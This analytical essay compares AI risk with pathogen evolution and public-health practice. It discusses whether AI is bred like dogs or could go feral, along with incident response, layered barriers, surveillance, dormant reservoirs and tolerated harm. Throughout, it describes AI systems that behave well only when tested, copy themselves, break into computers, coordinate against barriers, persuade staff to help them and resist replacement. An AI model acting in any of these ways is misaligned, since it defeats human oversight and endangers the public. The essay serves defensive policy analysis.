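The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had argued that competition between companies would favour selfish AI. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks AI is much further from uncontrolled evolution than this implies. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), he and Friederich compare today's AI systems to domesticated animals, because people control which of them reproduce. Dogs meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection as fully as wolves do, but breeders who remove aggressive dogs get docile ones. If developers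 retrain or withdraw systems that show signs of deceit, selection should work against deceit too.

Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" does not mean safe. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI to attack. They claim that selfishness and a drive to survive should be expected only when selection is blind. They agree that AI systems could pose a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

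Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* applies this argument to the *PNAS* paper, and the journal published a shorter version in July 2026. Boudry points out that people wrote the coding tests that decide which programs survive in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Müller and colleagues had objected that nobody controls the copying of models that anyone can download and modify. Hobbyists, companies and criminals select such models for different things, including the ability to get past filters. Boudry replies that many independent breeders also produced the different kinds of dog, and that a criminal who selects AI for attacks is also acting as a breeder.

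Boudry is right that this is not blind selection, but the distinction is less reassuring than he suggests. Doctors choose when to prescribe antibiotics and don't want resistant bacteria, but their prescriptions still select for resistance. Similarly, a company that withdraws every system it catches deceiving customers favours honest systems, but also any that deceive without getting caught. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would need selfish aims already in order to hide them, so hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They add that Darwinian selection could produce deceit only if it built up over many generations without the designers stopping it. This is a good reply to the claim that evolution will produce deceitful AI but, as they acknowledge, it offers little comfort if training produces deceitful AI some other way.

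In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that developers can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a system passes all of 3,000 tests, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,000. At a million uses a day, that would mean 1,000 failures a day. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing genetics. But a badly bred dog can bite only the people near it, while a developer may run millions of copies of the same flawed model. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention that crop breeding has sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

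Boudry also doubts that current systems deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings benefits from the deception because its genes become more common. He argues that a language model gains nothing comparable and produces deceptive text because it learned from people who deceive. He may be right about where the deception comes from, but that doesn't help the people it misleads. A system can also work against its operators while pursuing a task they gave it, even if it has no interest in its own survival.

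On timing, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. These abilities did not evolve, but they matter because a system that can copy itself no longer needs people to choose it for copying.

Müller and colleagues also asked in their *PNAS* paper whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the ancestors of SARS-CoV-2 had been evolving in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that they meant that people knew how new animal diseases could arise and could have regulated the routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, since many epidemiologists expected the next pandemic to be influenza. On either reading, the comparison is little help in predicting how soon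 AI might escape.

The practical disagreement is smaller than the theoretical one. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents and thinks some will probably get loose eventually. He objects to the general precautionary principle that Müller and colleagues invoke, because excessive caution can also kill people. For example, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots, even though COVID-19 caused far more clots. But he is more open to a narrower principle for catastrophic and irreversible risks, the kind Müller and colleagues have in mind.

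If AI does go feral, Boudry expects a long arms race instead of a catastrophe. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, that viruses often become less lethal, and that computer security has kept malware in check for decades. The first two comparisons are weak. A parasite that destroys its hosts dies with them, but an AI system depends on people only as long as they are needed to run its computers and electricity supply. Viruses also do not reliably become milder, as Markov and colleagues argue.

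Malware is better evidence, but mostly about human opponents. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses do not mutate, so they improve mainly when people rewrite them. Decades of computer security therefore show that defenders can keep up with human planners. It is much less clear how well they would do against planners that can copy themselves and work continuously.

### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

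There are reasons not to use disease as a model at all. A pathogen attacks bodies, which change little and which doctors have studied for centuries. An AI system could attack computers, power grids, banks or public opinion, and few of these have defences designed for such an attacker. Public health also has treaties, reporting rules and laboratory safety standards, built up over many decades and with far more money than AI safety has. These are good reasons not to expect whole institutions, such as WHO's influenza network, to work if copied for AI. Individual practices may still work, depending on why they work against pathogens.

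The usefulness of the pathogen model also depends on how control fails. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a framework for responding when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The framework separates accidents from adversarial cases. In an accident, many AI systems might interact faster than people can supervise them, and disconnecting them stops the trouble. Automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading when share prices plunge, suit this kind of failure. In an adversarial case, the AI system works against the response, so Gruetzemacher recommends measures that escalate in stages and stay in place until people have verified that the threat is gone.

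An evolving pathogen falls between an accident and an adversary that plans ahead. Unlike an accident, it adapts to the response, but it cannot anticipate it. Practices that work against pathogens may therefore fail against an AI system that can anticipate the response.

### Acting early

The harm from antibiotic resistance usually builds slowly enough for people to notice and correct mistakes in their early efforts against it. Stewart compares the first of these efforts with those to reduce the risks of advanced AI. In Stewart's reading, resistance became an urgent problem only in the late 1960s, more than 20 years after Fleming's warning. By then, over 80% of *S. aureus* infections were resistant to penicillin, both in and outside hospitals.

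The warning had limited effect. Manufacturers in the 1940s put penicillin in lipstick, toothpaste and lozenges. Nobody seems to have studied how common resistant strains were outside hospitals until 1957. The Swann report came sixteen years after Britain approved antibiotics in animal feed. Even so, policymakers could learn from what had gone wrong. Scientists had watched *S. aureus* become resistant in the laboratory as early as 1942, and by the late 1940s they largely agreed about the danger. Opinion on AI was more divided when Stewart wrote in 2023. In a 2022 survey, 18% of machine-learning experts thought that aligning AI with human aims was not a real problem or not an important one.

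Stewart also expected much poorer feedback on AI, since nobody can study a superhuman system before one exists. Researchers now have more to study, including the self-copying experiments. But an AI system that plans could still prevent any gradual warning by causing no trouble until it was strong enough to succeed. That makes early action more important, since there may be no chance to correct a mistake, but also harder to justify to voters, because officials cannot point to a rising number of victims.

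### Several independent barriers

Combination therapy works against HIV because a mutation that defeats one drug usually does nothing against the others. Barriers around an AI system can multiply protection in the same way. If each of three barriers fails once in a hundred attempts, and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in a million. But if a single software fault disables all of them in one attempt in a thousand, the combined failure rate is about one in a thousand, and adding a fourth barrier with the same fault would hardly lower it.

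A pathogen finds a weakness shared by several countermeasures by accident, as when a plasmid happens to carry resistance to several drugs, but an AI system that can plan would look for one. It could also get past one barrier and wait, whereas a virus with a single resistance mutation gains nothing from it while the other drugs in a combination are working. Barriers designed to stop one AI agent at a time may fail against a group. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had coordinated with one another.

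The principle still holds, but designers have to build in independence and test it. Gruetzemacher favours barriers that depend on physical or mathematical limits, because people then don't have to outwit the system. Robots could be designed to stop working unless people regularly renewed a cryptographic permission that the hardware checks. Staff could keep the ability to shut down power stations by hand. A system could still get past such barriers by persuading staff to help it, but the attempt might fail or expose the system.

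### Surveillance

Random sampling works for viruses because a virus does not behave differently when a laboratory examines it. A few hundred random samples will usually find a variant that causes 1% of infections. An AI system that recognized a test might behave well until the test was over. If 1% of copies would misbehave in use, but those copies behave well in nine tests out of ten, testing 300 copies once each gives only a 26% chance of catching one. If they behave well in every test, no number of tests will reveal them. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system would be expected to hide its misbehavior if it understood how people were selecting it.

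Tracking where AI systems come from avoids part of this problem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings but say that regulators cannot enforce it without something to measure. They would assess whether a system can

- create copies of itself,
- pass changes on to those copies,
- generate new variations,
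- come under selection, whether from users, markets or tests, and
- reach outside resources such as cloud computers.

Developers of high-impact AI agents would also keep lineage records, which list changes to each agent's instructions, memory, tools and underlying model. Each version would carry a digital signature that could be revoked. Rana and Singh also want firm limits, such as a ban on agents acquiring cloud computing by themselves.

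An unsigned copy would be suspicious even if it behaved well, which is an advantage over testing. But the records cover only developers who keep them, and someone still has to find the unsigned copy. Hospitals discover untracked resistant strains when patients arrive ill and the usual drug fails. An escaped AI system that did nothing noticeable would give no comparable sign that it existed.

### Reservoirs

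Some of the dormant HIV in a patient's immune cells reactivates even during treatment, so once the drugs stop, the virus soon reappears and doctors learn that a reservoir remains. The dormant virus cannot detect that treatment has stopped and choose that moment to return.

Gruetzemacher considers an AI system that leaves dormant copies behind when people contain it. Containment cuts off what the system needs to operate, such as data centres, networks or electricity, while neutralization removes the threat itself. If people lift containment before they have neutralized the system, they face the same threat again, and the system may have learned from its failed attempt. It could also choose when to return, so several quiet months after the networks reopened would mean little, whereas several months without the virus rebounding after a patient stopped HIV treatment would be encouraging.

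Gruetzemacher's surest remedy is to keep some containment in place indefinitely, much as doctors treat HIV for life. Generic HIV pills cost poorer countries well under $100 a year per patient and let people live normally, but disconnecting networks would interrupt supplies of food and medicine. When malaria and tuberculosis cases became rare, donors and governments abandoned control programmes that cost far less than this. Gruetzemacher expects people to be similarly tempted to restore networks when a contained AI system shows no sign of activity. Replacing the affected equipment would give nearly complete confidence, but he doubts that any society would pay for it unless the damage had already been enormous.

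Boudry also favours building AI to hunt down the escaped system. Gruetzemacher warns that such an AI would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. Medicine has a rough parallel in viruses that kill bacteria, but a virus, unlike an AI, cannot decide to stop attacking its target.

An AI system that can plan might be easier to manage than a virus in one respect, because threats can influence it. A government that could keep people fed during a network shutdown could credibly threaten one, and Gruetzemacher argues that the threat might discourage an AI system from trying to take control. But a system that expected its developers to replace it soon might have little to lose and take the risk anyway.

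### Renewing countermeasures

Updating vaccines works reasonably well against influenza because a strain chosen in February is usually still a fair match the following winter. AI is changing faster. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. The measure is the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time. Over *t* months, the length grows by a factor of

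2^(t / 3.6)

The table compares this growth with some public health cycles. The last row shows what would happen if the pace held for three years, which is far from certain.

| Cycle | Duration | Growth in AI task length |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine in the US, from advisers' vote to approval | 3 months | 1.8 times |
| Influenza vaccine, from choice of strain to first doses | 6 months | 3.2 times |
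| Time between yearly vaccine updates | 12 months | 10 times |
| Setting up the UK's antibiotic subscription pilot | 36 months | About 1,000 times |

A safeguard that developers tested only on last winter's models may be unreliable by the summer, although a model that can do tasks three times as long is not necessarily three times as dangerous or as hard to control. Publishing a planned safeguard also carries a risk that announcing a vaccine strain does not, because an AI system could learn of the safeguard and prepare for it.

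The source of the growth matters even more for the comparison. Resistant bacteria improve by reproducing in patients, whereas the tasks AI systems can complete get longer because developers train new models. An escaped copy would not automatically improve at the same pace. If the trend continued for a year and defenders had the newest models, those models could complete tasks about ten times as long as the escaped copy could. Defenders would then gain an advantage over time, which rarely happens with antibiotics.

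That advantage would disappear if the newer models escaped too, or if the old one learned to improve itself. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* therefore recommends that AI development stay slow enough for people to evaluate and control the results. Developers and governments could choose to slow down, though doing so would have drawbacks. Doctors can reduce selection for resistance, but they have no such direct control over how fast bacteria evolve.

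### A tolerated level of harm

Managing an endemic disease means accepting some harm because preventing all of it would take too many resources. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues make a related argument about AI in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argue that as more developers become able to build a dangerous capability, keeping it out of every model becomes less feasible, so societies also need to reduce the harm it does. They group the measures into avoiding a harmful use, defending against it, and remedying the damage. For AI-assisted fraud, these might mean prosecuting the fraudsters, training bank staff to recognize fake voices, and refunding the victims.

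Endemic disease management suits frequent, limited harms. Banks already tolerate some fraud and companies some malware, and both can spend more when losses rise. The approach assumes that harm settles around a measurable level and that people can still do better after a bad year.

That assumption fails for rare disasters even when no planner is involved. A disease that kills 40,000 people every year causes as many deaths on average as a threat with a 1% annual chance of killing 4 million. But the second threat would cause no deaths in about nine decades out of ten. Officials who set budgets by past deaths would spend steadily on the disease and probably nothing on the other threat.

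Gruetzemacher would ideally have governments restrict networks or data centres once an AI system had done about as much harm as the restrictions would cause. This rule is reasonable for accidents, because the damage so far gives some idea of what will follow. But an AI system that plans could stay below the threshold while it prepared, so the rule would delay the response until the response was least likely to work. Governments would have to act against such a system based on what it was able to do and whether it had escaped supervision, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. As a result, they would sometimes shut down expensive infrastructure over a false alarm.
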